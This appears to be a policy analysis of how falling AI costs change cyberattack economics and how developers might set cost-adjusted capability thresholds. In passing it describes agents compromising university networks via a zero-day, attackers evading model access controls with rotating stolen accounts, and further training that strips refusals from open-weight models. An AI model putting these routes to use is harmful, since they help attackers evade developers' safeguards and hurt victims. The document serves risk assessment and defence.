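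A weak harness makes a model look less capable, and raising the budget may not fix this. AISI says its own simple harness lowers success rates. Feedback from the harness can matter a great deal. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the success rate rose by 25.2 percentage points if the harness indicated whether each answer was right, and by only 9.3 points if it didn't.

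That kind of feedback is realistic for an exploit, because an attacker can usually see whether it worked. It gives the agent too much help with a business-logic flaw if the attacker couldn't confirm the finding automatically. The evaluator should therefore give the agent only the feedback an attacker would have.

Evaluators should also try at least two harnesses on a sample of the tasks before paying for the full set of long runs. If one solves many more tasks for the same money, the curve from the weaker harness would mostly reflect that harness's limits.

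## How cost changes who can attack what

A capability curve shows what an agent can do for a given budget. Whether anyone would spend that budget on an attack depends on what they stand to gain and whether they could get the same thing for less.

### When an attack pays

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, model a criminal who only wants money. The value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it. Listing the costs of running the attack and of getting caught separately gives a test of whether it is worthwhile:

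```
N × v > C_find + C_exploit + C_run + C_caught
```

N is the number of potential victims, and v is the average gain the attacker expects from each, including those who lose nothing. The attacker pays C_find and C_exploit once, however many victims there are. C_run covers costs that grow with the size of the attack, such as servers and staff. C_caught is the chance of detection times what the attacker would lose if detected. That loss could be their freedom or just an exploit that stops working once the maintainer learns about it.

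Passing this test isn't enough if another route gives the same gain for less. Someone who can buy a working password for $50 has no reason to spend $1,000 on an exploit.

High fixed costs used to protect software with few users. An attacker has to understand a program before finding a flaw in it, whether it has a thousand users or a million. Suppose each potential victim is worth $5 after running costs, and ignore detection:

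```
finding and exploiting a flaw costs $50,000: $50,000 / $5 = 10,000 users to break even
finding and exploiting a flaw costs $1,000:  $1,000 / $5  = 200 users to break even
```

The assumed gain of $5 per user may be too high. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker who spends $1,000 up front would need at least several thousand users to make any profit, which implies a gain of well under $1 per user. At 25 cents per user, the break-even points are 200,000 and 4,000 users, still a fifty-fold difference.

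Running costs limit how far the break-even point can fall. In one of the paper's tests, a model took over a logged-in banking session and sent $500 to another account, using about $3 of tokens. The real bank would have asked the customer to confirm the payment. If an attacker spent $3 on each potential victim and expected to gain $5 from each, $2 would be left, and a $1,000 exploit would need 500 users to break even. If running costs were above $5 per victim, even a free exploit would lose money.

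AI can also increase v. A model found over 600 passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron, about twice as many as a conventional scanner found. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the scanner. Another model worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use. Running that model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or at least $13 for each of the 150 employees. That was a lot to spend on a random victim in 2025, but token prices have fallen since.

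### Software that was too small to attack

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues also tested the idea on 200 Chrome browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read their code for $270 and reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, three of which were high severity. They don't give the hours they spent checking, so the second line below assumes an hour per report at $150:

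```
search only:   $270 / 3                 = $90 per high-severity flaw
with checking: ($270 + 54 × $150) / 3   = $2,790 per high-severity flaw
```

Even with 1,000 users, an attacker would have to gain 9 cents per user to cover the search, or $2.79 per user to cover both the search and the checking. The paper concluded that such attacks probably weren't yet worthwhile, and the models of the time also couldn't write the exploits. The paper's conclusion is now out of date because agents can test many of their own findings, which makes much of the checking cheap, and can write working exploits.

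The skill required has fallen too. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. This is only one success, and a reporter who found nothing would probably not have written about it. Still, more than 40,000 sites use the plugin, so at $5 per site the flaw would be worth up to $200,000 to a criminal.

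Heelan expects the same for small devices and is almost certain that agents using models from 2025 could turn the firmware of many routers and cameras into working exploits within a week.

A program's number of users can be a poor guide to its worth to an attacker. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a barely maintained component can let an attacker into the more sensitive systems around it. At $5 per user, a program with 50 users is worth $250, but the program could be worth far more if one of those users is a hospital.

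### Many targets, or one that is guarded

Irregular argues that expected cost per success matters most to attackers who can try many systems, retry failed attacks and suffer little from failure. These attackers also benefit because defenders have to pick out real attacks among failed attempts and ordinary traffic.

An attacker who wants one particular, well-guarded system faces a different problem. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may then close that route for good, and it can cause legal or political trouble. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the operation. With unlimited money, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is:

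```
P = q / [1 − (1 − q)(1 − d)]

q = 5%,  d = 0%:   P = 100%
q = 5%,  d = 5%:   P = 51%
q = 5%,  d = 50%:  P = 10%
q = 50%, d = 50%:  P = 67%
```

The formula for the chance of success doesn't include the price of an attempt. If half of all failures end the operation, the chance of success stays at 10% even if attempts become a hundred times cheaper, but rises to 67% if they become ten times more reliable. The simulated networks in AISI's early tests had no defenders, so failures couldn't end the operation (d = 0). Costs from those tests therefore apply better to attackers with many targets than to an attacker with one guarded target.

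Cheap tokens can still help the careful attacker indirectly. As Heelan notes, an agent can develop an exploit offline on its own copy of the software, where mistakes have no consequences, and use it only once it works. This raises q before the first real attempt. But breaking in, moving between machines, keeping access and copying data out all require some decisions inside the real network, where one wrong action can end the operation.

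Records of misuse show a similar divide. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 69% used Claude to help develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. The sample includes only attackers Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so more careful ones may behave differently.

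The divide may also be narrowing. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm could result. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but the researchers also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help with live operations.

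### From $100,000 to $1,000

Irregular gives the example of a model that can do nothing new but cuts the cost of an attack from $100,000 to $1,000. The effect depends on the attacker's budget. Reliable budget figures for criminals and states are hard to find, so the table uses invented ones.

| Attacker | Assumed budget | At $100,000 per success | At $1,000 per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone criminal | $2,000 | 2% chance of any success | 86% chance of at least one |
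| Organised gang | $500,000 | 5 successes on average | 500 |
| State agency | $50 million | 500 | 50,000 |

The percentages are calculated assuming many cheap attempts, each with a small chance of success, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−budget / expected cost).

The lone criminal gains most, going from almost no chance to a good one. Besides money, this person also needs a harness, a way to reach victims and a way to collect the proceeds without getting caught. Technical skill seems to matter less than it used to. In Anthropic's data, a user's skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28).

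A gang could already pay $100,000 for an exploit that worked on enough people. If an exploit costs $1,000, the gang can attack programs with far fewer users and replace the exploit whenever a maintainer fixes the flaw. But a gang that only has enough staff to handle 20 victims a month has little use for 500 exploits. Zhuo and colleagues also treat labour as the main limit on this kind of attacker, and expect AI agents to ease that limit by choosing what to steal and adapting each attack to its victim.

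A state agency could afford either price, and Carlini, Nasr and colleagues thought in 2025 that models would add little for attackers who already had all the resources they needed. This is plausible for a single important target, but cheaper exploits may let a state attack more targets at once. An agency that has paid a lot for an exploit will usually save it for targets worth the risk of losing it. It could use a $1,000 exploit on a minor target if it could replace the exploit just as cheaply. Heelan expects a state's capacity to depend on how many tokens it can use rather than how many hackers it employs.

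The table's 50,000 successes are unrealistic because a state would run out of targets worth attacking before it reached that number. The same problem affects any forecast that simply divides a budget by a falling cost.

### Why attacks may grow more slowly than costs fall

Suppose one program has 10 million users, ten have at least a million, a hundred have at least 100,000 and so on. At $5 per user, an attacker who needs $50,000 per exploit can profitably attack about 1,000 programs. At $1,000 per exploit, the number rises to 50,000. But the extra programs are all small. Adding up their users gives:

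```
users exposed = 10 million × ln(10 million / break-even point)

break-even 10,000 users: 69 million
break-even 200 users:    108 million
```

If the cost falls fiftyfold, fifty times as many programs become worth attacking, but only 57% more users are exposed. Real software may follow a different pattern, and one person may use several of these programs. Still, the number of attacks could rise much faster than the number of victims.

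Attackers also have other ways in. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers choose the cheapest reliable one. To get into a company's build system, for example, an attacker might buy stolen credentials, trick a maintainer or recruit an insider.

The latest incident data partly supports this. In its 2025 report, the telecoms company Verizon attributed 20% of breaches to exploited vulnerabilities and 22% to stolen credentials. The new figures are 31% and 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) says this is the first time in the report's 19 years that stolen credentials haven't been the most common route. However, Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the fall in the credentials figure comes from Verizon separating out pretexting, in which an attacker talks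 someone into helping.

AI may not explain much of the rise in exploitation. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* says Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI, and Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations fixed vulnerabilities more slowly. The incidents in the DBIR took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they provide no evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

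The security company Mandiant also found, in its 2025 report, that exploits were the most common way for attackers to get in. They accounted for 33% of cases where investigators could identify the initial entry method, compared with 16% for stolen credentials and 14% for phishing emails. Mandiant investigates a different mix of victims from Verizon's, so the two sets of figures don't form a trend.

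Most exploited flaws were already public when attackers first used them. Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, which found first evidence of attacks on 884 vulnerabilities in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29% of them on or before the day of publication. If that share also applied to Verizon's breaches, only about 9% of all breaches would involve such a flaw:

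```
31% × 29% = 9%
```

The true share could easily be lower, because attackers can reuse a well-known flaw against thousands of organisations. Cheaper zero-day discovery would directly affect only this part of the total.

Exploits were also plentiful before the latest models. VulnCheck counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 of the vulnerabilities published in 2025, but by the end of the year it could confirm attacks on only about 1% of that year's vulnerabilities. Some of the exploits were probably useless, since VulnCheck warns about poor AI-generated code, and some attacks go unnoticed. Even so, a shortage of exploits doesn't seem to have held most attackers back.

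### What exploit brokers pay for

In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered the following prices, according to figures that Pesoli and colleagues take from TechCrunch:

| Target | Price offered |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5 million–$7 million |
| Android | Up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million–$5 million |
| Safari | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome | Up to $3 million |

Buyers at these prices are paying for reliability and stealth as well as exclusivity. Pesoli and colleagues model the price as depending on the exploit's usefulness, scarcity and exclusivity, the legal risks, and the available substitutes. Production cost affects the price only by changing supply. An exploit that an AI model writes for $1,000 isn't necessarily worth $3 million, because it may fail on half of all phones or use a flaw that someone else is about to report.

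The gap may be narrowing for browsers. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW combined three Chrome bugs into an attack that could run code on Windows. XBOW built it in six days with AI help, which is very fast for something that recently needed a specialist team. The headline gives a figure of $250,000, a twelfth of Crowdfense's top price for Chrome, though the attack is now worth far less to a broker because Google has fixed all three bugs.

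Attackers can also buy flaws from people who would otherwise report them legally. Google paid over $17 million in vulnerability rewards in 2025, more than 40% above the previous year. That total would buy two or three iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's prices. Cheap discovery could greatly increase the supply of ordinary flaws to reward programmes without much affecting the market for the most expensive exploits.

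### Where cheap discovery has reached attackers

The strongest reason to expect more attacks is that exploits for known flaws are arriving sooner. This matters most for organisations that patch quickly. Suppose the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an exploit falls from five days to half a day, which is how long Mythos Preview took for a Linux flaw. An organisation that takes 30 days to install patches was exposed for 25 days and is now exposed for 29.5. An organisation that takes five days was safe from this attacker and is now exposed for 4.5 days.

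Defenders' own discoveries can start this race. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports on a major flaw that AI found in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Attempted attacks surged as details leaked online, while researchers hurried to fix the flaw. C_find was close to zero in the attackers' inequality because someone else had already paid for the discovery.

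There is also some evidence that attackers have used AI to find zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an exploit that criminals planned to use on a large scale against a popular system administration tool. Google's researchers are highly confident that a model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained long tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and may have prevented the attack.

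That exploit bypassed only two-factor authentication, so the attacker still needed a valid username and password. Attackers can often use stolen passwords and zero-days together, as well as one instead of the other, and cheaper exploits can make old stolen passwords valuable again.

AI is also making passwords cheaper to steal. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used agents to take over a cloud resource and then plan, build and run a mass credential theft campaign, all in under six hours. If AI cuts the cost of stealing credentials and of exploiting vulnerabilities by the same proportion, attackers have little reason to switch from one to the other, but they can afford more of both.

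*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes the most detailed real case. In September 2026, an attacker whom Amazon links to China gave agents a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities and told them to gain control of a machine. The agents ran on Cairn, a free framework that searches for a path from a starting point to a goal.

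At one university, the agents began with cheap methods. They spent about 16 hours on a database that didn't require a password but failed to take over the machine it ran on. They also tried to exploit a well-known older flaw in another service. They then collected about 80 real usernames from public pages and spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, but none worked.

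Finally, they looked at an open-source tool for labelling medical images and found a previously unknown flaw in how it handled the names of uploaded files. They could write files anywhere on the server about 11 minutes after starting to map the tool's interface. In a later session, they used this to gain full control.

The agents turned to a zero-day only when cheaper methods had failed, which fits the substitution argument. But the zero-day was the quickest part of the operation, and it was in a specialised program that human attackers might not have bothered to study. Running one agent for a full day would cost about $225 at about $9.40 an hour, the rate of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on AISI's Zero Energy network, and running several in parallel would cost more. The operator had to intervene only once, to direct the agents into a second university's network.

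Amazon learned about the operation because the attacker had left the control system open to the internet, so similar attacks by more careful attackers may have gone unnoticed. However, TechTarget reports that Verizon and Anthropic found uncommon techniques in fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted attacker actions. So far, attackers seem to be using AI mostly to carry out familiar techniques faster.

On this evidence, attacks will probably increase as discovery gets cheaper, but by a much smaller factor than the cost falls. The largest increases will likely be in attacks on recently patched flaws and on neglected software, where attackers previously lacked the time or a reason to attack.

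### Defenders have to fix what they find

Defenders can search the same code as attackers and buy tokens at the same price. But a defender has to fix every serious flaw, whereas an attacker needs only one that the defender missed. In the OpenBSD campaign, $20,000 paid for at least 24 findings. If each fix took eight hours at $150 an hour, the defender would pay at least another $28,800. An attacker would instead pay to exploit the best of the findings.

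A simple model shows when this asymmetry matters. Suppose a program has 20 exploitable flaws, and one search finds each of them with probability q. The defender searches first and fixes everything found. The attacker then searches with an equally good tool:

```
chance the attacker finds a remaining flaw = 1 − [1 − q(1 − q)]^20

q = 10%: 85%
q = 50%: 99.7%
q = 90%: 85%
q = 99%: 18%
```

Better tools help the attacker at first and then the defender. When a search finds 50% of flaws, the defender leaves about ten behind and the attacker finds half of those. At 99%, there is usually nothing left to find. In the model, each search has an independent chance of finding a given flaw. In practice, a tool may miss the same flaws every time, so an attacker would do better with a different tool from the defender's. A defender can reduce that risk by searching with several AI models.

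Assuming that the defender fixes everything is much less realistic. Anthropic's dashboard showed that maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the flaws reported to them. If the defender in the model found 99% of the flaws but fixed only an eighth of those, more than 17 of the 20 would remain, and the attacker would almost certainly find one. For many projects, paying for more fixes would therefore help more than paying for more searching.

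Volunteer maintainers are in the worst position. Pesoli and colleagues note that many can't afford to run AI-driven vulnerability searches themselves but still have to handle reports from people who can. Irregular points out that thorough monitoring can cost more than the attacks it is meant to detect.

Defenders do have some advantages. They can search for vulnerabilities before releasing the software, when there are no users to attack, and a single patch protects everyone who installs it. A patch can also destroy an exploit before the attacker recovers its cost, which makes investing in exploits riskier.

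### Who can get the models

The inequality assumes that the attacker can get a model capable of the attack. Developers can make that harder, which raises C_find and C_exploit. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic vets customers for Mythos 5.2, blocks clearly harmful requests on its most capable models, and offers a verification programme for defenders whose work looks like an attack.

If a weaker public model can do the same job at a higher price, restricting the stronger one makes an attack more expensive but not impossible. Judging by the Firefox exploits, an attacker limited to Opus 4.6 might pay about nine times as much per exploit as an attacker with Mythos Preview. This would stop some lone criminals but hardly any states. The restriction also loses much of its value once a public model becomes as capable as the restricted one. XBOW built its Chrome attack with a public model,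 and Otto used free ones.

Many attackers don't pay list prices. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that give attackers anonymous access to premium models by automatically registering accounts, using up their free trials and moving on to new ones. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who used an exposed access token to enter a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware. The company would normally be billed for this use.

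Stolen access also costs money, because attackers must replace the accounts that developers catch and close. Suppose each stolen account costs $20 and lasts for $200 worth of tokens before the developer closes it. A search that uses $20,000 worth of tokens would then take 100 accounts and cost the attacker $2,000, and some work would be lost each time an account closed. Faster detection raises the cost. If each account lasted for only $10 worth of tokens, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts and pay $40,000, twice the list price of the tokens.

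None of this applies to an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware. Zhuo and colleagues point out that a little further training can remove a model's refusals, and that developers can't update the safeguards in copies already downloaded. The tokens can also be very cheap. At the prices AISI paid for long runs, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If the cheaper model can do the task at all, a fairly low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep retrying.

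## Setting a threshold that takes cost into account

Cheaper exploits make much more difference to a lone criminal than to a state agency. To set a useful capability threshold, a developer or regulator therefore has to decide which attackers to worry about and estimate how much they can spend. The leading developers' current cyber thresholds mostly don't specify either.

### The thresholds in use

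OpenAI has two main cyber thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires it to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before deploying a High model, and to have safeguards for a Critical model even during development. OpenAI defines High in *Strengthening cyber resilience* and Critical in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also uses three cyber tiers, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and EU law.

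Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber level. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats cyber offence as one of four main risks but leaves developers to define their own levels. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers one way to define them in its template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025).

| Threshold | Key words | Cost or budget | Attacker |
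|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or real help with stealthy intrusions | None | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new kinds of attack, without human help | None | None |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" | None | Small organisations |
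| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | None | None |
| EU code, cyber offence | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | None | Any malicious actor |
| METR's template | Damaging attacks at costs "comparable to or less than" those of human experts | Relative to experts | None |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold at all. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under a separate compliance framework, which also uses tiers.

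Developers do include resources in their thresholds for other risks. For chemical and biological weapons, Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and Anthropic bases its threshold for novel weapons on a team with, for example, millions of dollars. Both companies also include cost in their thresholds for automating AI research. Google requires costs roughly comparable to those of human researchers, and Anthropic requires them to be within a factor of five. OpenAI's governance framework gives a figure for the harm from a single incident, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but not for the attacker's costs.

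Some results are impossible to classify if a threshold leaves out cost. Suppose a model writes a zero-day exploit for a hardened system once in 1,000 runs, at $20 per run. It can do the task without human help, but each success costs $20,000 on average. OpenAI's definitions don't settle whether that counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the High threshold sounds vague and the Critical one extremely high. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one reason precise wording is hard to write is that capabilities considered advanced today may later become routine in defensive work.

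### From an attacker's budget to a dollar line

A cost-adjusted threshold starts with one harm and one kind of attacker. The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing a detailed scenario that covers the attacker, the flaws and techniques they would use, the stages of the attack and its likely impact. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) quantifies nine such scenarios. For each one, it uses expert estimates to link a model's benchmark scores to the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. A developer could use such estimates to decide which harms are large enough to need a threshold.

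Suppose a criminal wants to break into small companies' servers through a flaw in software they all use, and then demand a ransom. The criminal has a budget, B, of $1,000 to spend on tokens for an exploit, an amount that Irregular considers within reach of this kind of attacker.

The developer then has to decide how likely the attacker's success can be before it becomes unacceptable. With many cheap attempts, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − e^(−B / E), where E is the expected cost per success. An expected cost equal to the budget still gives the attacker a 63% chance, so the line has to be well above the budget. To keep the chance below 10%:

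```
E > $1,000 / −ln(1 − 0.10) = $9,500
```

Rounding up gives a threshold of $10,000. This limits each attacker's chance of success, but not the total number of successful attacks. If 1,000 criminals each spend $1,000, they will have about 100 successes in total. A regulator who wants no more than one success on average would need a threshold of $1 million. The $10,000 threshold is therefore reasonable for harms that society can absorb repeatedly, but not for a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

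Next, the evaluator needs tasks that represent the hard steps of the attack. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) recommends deriving these tasks from a model of the risk before choosing the test settings. In this example, the hard steps are finding a flaw in software exposed to the internet and writing an exploit that works remotely. If the criminal needs both, failing at either one stops the attack, so the evaluator can spend most of the money on whichever step looks harder. But if the criminal could use a recently patched flaw instead, the evaluator has to rule out that route too.

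The tasks should be no harder than the real attack, because failing a harder task provides little reassurance that a model can't carry out the attack. A model that can't do an easier version probably can't do the real attack either. Success on an easier version doesn't prove that the model has reached the threshold, and OpenAI uses some of its tests only to rule out that a model has reached one.

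By the rule of three, an evaluator would have to spend about $30,000 on one task without a success to show at 95% confidence that a success costs more than $10,000 on average. According to AISI, a run costs up to $20 on most of Irregular's hard challenges and almost $100 on a few. $30,000 would pay for 1,500 runs at $20 each, or 300 at $100.

This test produces many false alarms. A model with a true expected cost of $100,000, ten times the line, would still succeed at least once in 26% of such tests. The evaluator can reduce this by deciding beforehand to allow one success, but the test then needs a larger budget. If x is the number of successes to expect from a model exactly on the line:

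```
chance of 0 or 1 successes = e^(−x) × (1 + x) = 0.05
x = 4.74
4.74 × $10,000 = $47,400
```

With this budget, the model whose successes cost $100,000 each would fail the test only about 8% of the time. The team has to set the budget before the test starts. If it spends $30,000, sees one success and then extends the test to $47,400, its chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold rises from 5% to almost 8%.

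### Adding an expiry date

A result that holds today may not hold for long if the cost of a success keeps falling. If that cost falls by a factor of r each year and the result must hold for t years, the evaluator has to raise both figures by r^t. For a sixfold annual fall and six months:

```
6^0.5 = 2.45

expected cost to show today: 2.45 × $10,000 = $24,500
spending without a success:  3 × $24,500    = $73,500
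```

The sixfold rate is a planning assumption, because there doesn't seem to be a published measurement of how fast the cost per success falls on cyber tasks. The best evidence in Anthropic's prices is the fall from $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to $8 for Mythos 5.2 in November, with output prices falling by the same proportion. That is a 3.1-fold fall in seven months, or about sevenfold a year if it continued. This estimate compares only two models from one company, and the cost per success may have fallen faster because the newer model is stronger. Irregular gives a hypothetical example of a tenfold fall, in which a $500 task costs $50 a year later.

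The table gives the spending without a success that a $10,000 line requires at different rates.

| Annual fall in cost | Result holds for 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Threefold | $39,500 | $52,000 | $90,000 |
| Sixfold | $47,000 | $73,500 | $180,000 |
| Tenfold | $53,300 | $94,900 | $300,000 |

Dollar lines go out of date quickly, but an expiry date makes this manageable. A team with only $50,000 to spend can calculate how long a clean result would last:

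```
months = 12 × ln($50,000 / $30,000) / ln(6) = 3.4
```

If costs fell tenfold a year, the result would last 2.7 months.

The formula also gives the cheapest interval between tests, which is 1 / ln(r) years. This is about 6.7 months for a sixfold annual fall and about 5.2 months for a tenfold fall. At a sixfold fall, testing every three months costs $188,000 a year, compared with $147,000 for every six months and $180,000 for once a year.

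The right rate depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know when anyone will be able to buy an ability for $10,000 should use a rate that includes the effect of new models, as the comparison between the two Mythos models does. A developer testing one model can probably use a lower rate, because that model's abilities stay the same while hardware and harnesses improve.

Steady rates don't account for sudden jumps. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra took over the network in every completed run. No reasonable margin on the older model's result would have covered that difference, so each substantially stronger model needs its own test. However, AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. An attacker can use whichever model is cheaper for the job, so a regulator should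 consider older models as well.

### Allowing for better harnesses

Attackers may also have a better harness than the evaluator. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the attacker a fixed compute budget and measuring how much they can improve an agent with it. The attacker has no outside help, but can repeat attempts, let each one run longer or have the model rewrite its instructions after a failure. They can also train the model on its own successes or have it redesign the agent's workflow.

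Wei and colleagues tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. A single attempt succeeded 58% of the time on average. With eight hours of processing on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36, an attacker could raise this by more than 40%, to at least 81%. Rewriting the model's instructions worked best and needed only one extra call to the model after each failure. Training the model on just 33 successful attempts also improved its results on new tasks, but longer training made its attempts more alike, so retrying helped less.

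Part of that 40% comes from making more attempts, which the expected cost per success already includes, so a harness margin only needs to cover what better instructions, training and workflows add beyond retrying. The tasks were also fairly easy, and the model is now old. The experiment is good evidence that attackers can improve an agent cheaply, but not a reliable guide to how large the margin should be.

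A twofold harness margin would raise the cost of the $73,500 test to $147,000. Allowing for the elevenfold difference that Lu and Chen found between two harnesses would raise it to about $808,000. Running the main test on the best of several harnesses should allow a smaller margin.

Anthropic's first policy required a fixed safety margin, a sixfold buffer between tested models and a capability threshold, but the company removed it in October 2024. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that some tests lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. The company instead asked evaluators to match the effort expected from attackers and give informal estimates of future progress. This was more flexible than a fixed number but harder for outsiders to check. A stated margin with an expiry date would let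 them see the developer's assumptions and recalculate the result with their own.

### Early warnings and what happens on crossing

Developers need warning before a model reaches a threshold, because safeguards take time to build. Google uses alert thresholds to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. For the $10,000 threshold, a six-month alert threshold would be $24,500. If the estimated cost of a success falls below the alert threshold, the developer should start preparing safeguards and test again sooner. If it falls below $10,000, the developer should apply the safeguards immediately.

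The usual schedules for re-testing fit this fairly well. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six because the shorter one led to rushed tests. METR's template calls for a full assessment of the most capable models at least every six months, and lighter tests with each doubling of effective compute, a measure of training that includes better methods. A new harness or a large price cut should also trigger a new test, even if the model hasn't changed.

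A threshold based on success rate gives developers an incentive to spend too little on testing, because a small test budget makes a model look safer. A cost-adjusted threshold can reverse that incentive if developers have to treat the threshold as crossed until a test shows otherwise. A team that stops after spending $2 can't show that, so the safeguards would apply.

OpenAI followed a similar rule in August 2026, when it took precautions with its upcoming model Astra before it had shown that the model had reached the Critical level. After a few days of tests, the company concluded that it couldn't rule that level out. It tightened its security controls, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. It also planned for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

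A developer could follow this rule and still spend the money badly. Spending $73,500 on a harness that keeps repeating the same failed command provides very little reassurance. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing both the number of attempts and their length until the results level off, and publishing evidence of the plateau. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which would test whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its compute increases. An outside evaluator could also choose the tasks and repeat part of the test.

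The cost of testing isn't a good excuse for testing too little. Irregular argues that spending on evaluation should be proportional to the damage at stake. $73,500 is less than 0.01% of the $1 billion of damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The response should also depend on how the developer plans to release the model. If it sells access, it can vet customers, monitor their use and tighten controls when a result expires. It can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the result has to hold for much longer. Even if costs fell only threefold a year, a success would have to cost at least $270,000 now to still cost at least $10,000 in three years, and the test to show that would cost $810,000.

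### Other ways to draw the line

The same test result can cross one kind of threshold but not another. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 2% of runs, each run costs $5, and a human expert who charges $150 an hour would need eight hours. The thresholds in the table are examples.

| Type of threshold | Line | Result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a fixed token limit | 10% of runs | 2% | No |
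| Absolute cost | Less than $10,000 per success | $250 | Yes |
| Cost relative to a human expert | Less than $1,200 per success | $250 | Yes |
| Human task length | 50% success on eight-hour tasks | 2% | No |

A success rate at a fixed token limit is the easiest threshold to measure and to compare between models. But it doesn't distinguish an attack that costs $250 from one that costs $25,000, and the result can depend heavily on the limit. This threshold is best for tracking progress under constant conditions, as AISI did with its 2.5-million-token limit.

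An absolute dollar threshold best fits attackers who have limited money but can try many times. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the attackers' budget. Publishing results for several budgets would let readers who disagree with that choice apply their own.

A threshold set relative to the cost of a human expert measures whether AI makes an attack cheaper than hiring someone, without requiring an estimate of the attacker's budget. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* uses a similar condition, counting a Cybench task as solved only if the AI costs no more than a human. However, experts' wages change slowly, so in practice this threshold goes out of date about as fast as an absolute one. It also doesn't help if the attacker could never have hired an expert, because an AI success that costs more than an expert may still give them a new ability.

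METR's template combines this cost condition with a test that a model could easily fail even if it meets the condition. Under that test, a model reaches the tier when it can solve, with 50% reliability, tasks that take a median expert eight hours. That expert would cost about $1,200. AISI's most expensive runs, at its 50-million-token limit, cost just under $60, so a model that succeeded in only one run in 20 would already match the expert on cost. The 50% requirement is therefore far too strict for an attacker who can retry cheaply, though it makes sense for one who needs reliability.

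Fuzzers are a useful benchmark for finding flaws, especially in open-source software that people already fuzz. They are a poor benchmark for developing exploits because a fuzzer only finds the crash. As people fuzz a program more thoroughly, the fuzzer's next finding also gets more expensive, so an agent can cross the threshold by becoming cheaper in comparison, even though its own cost hasn't changed.

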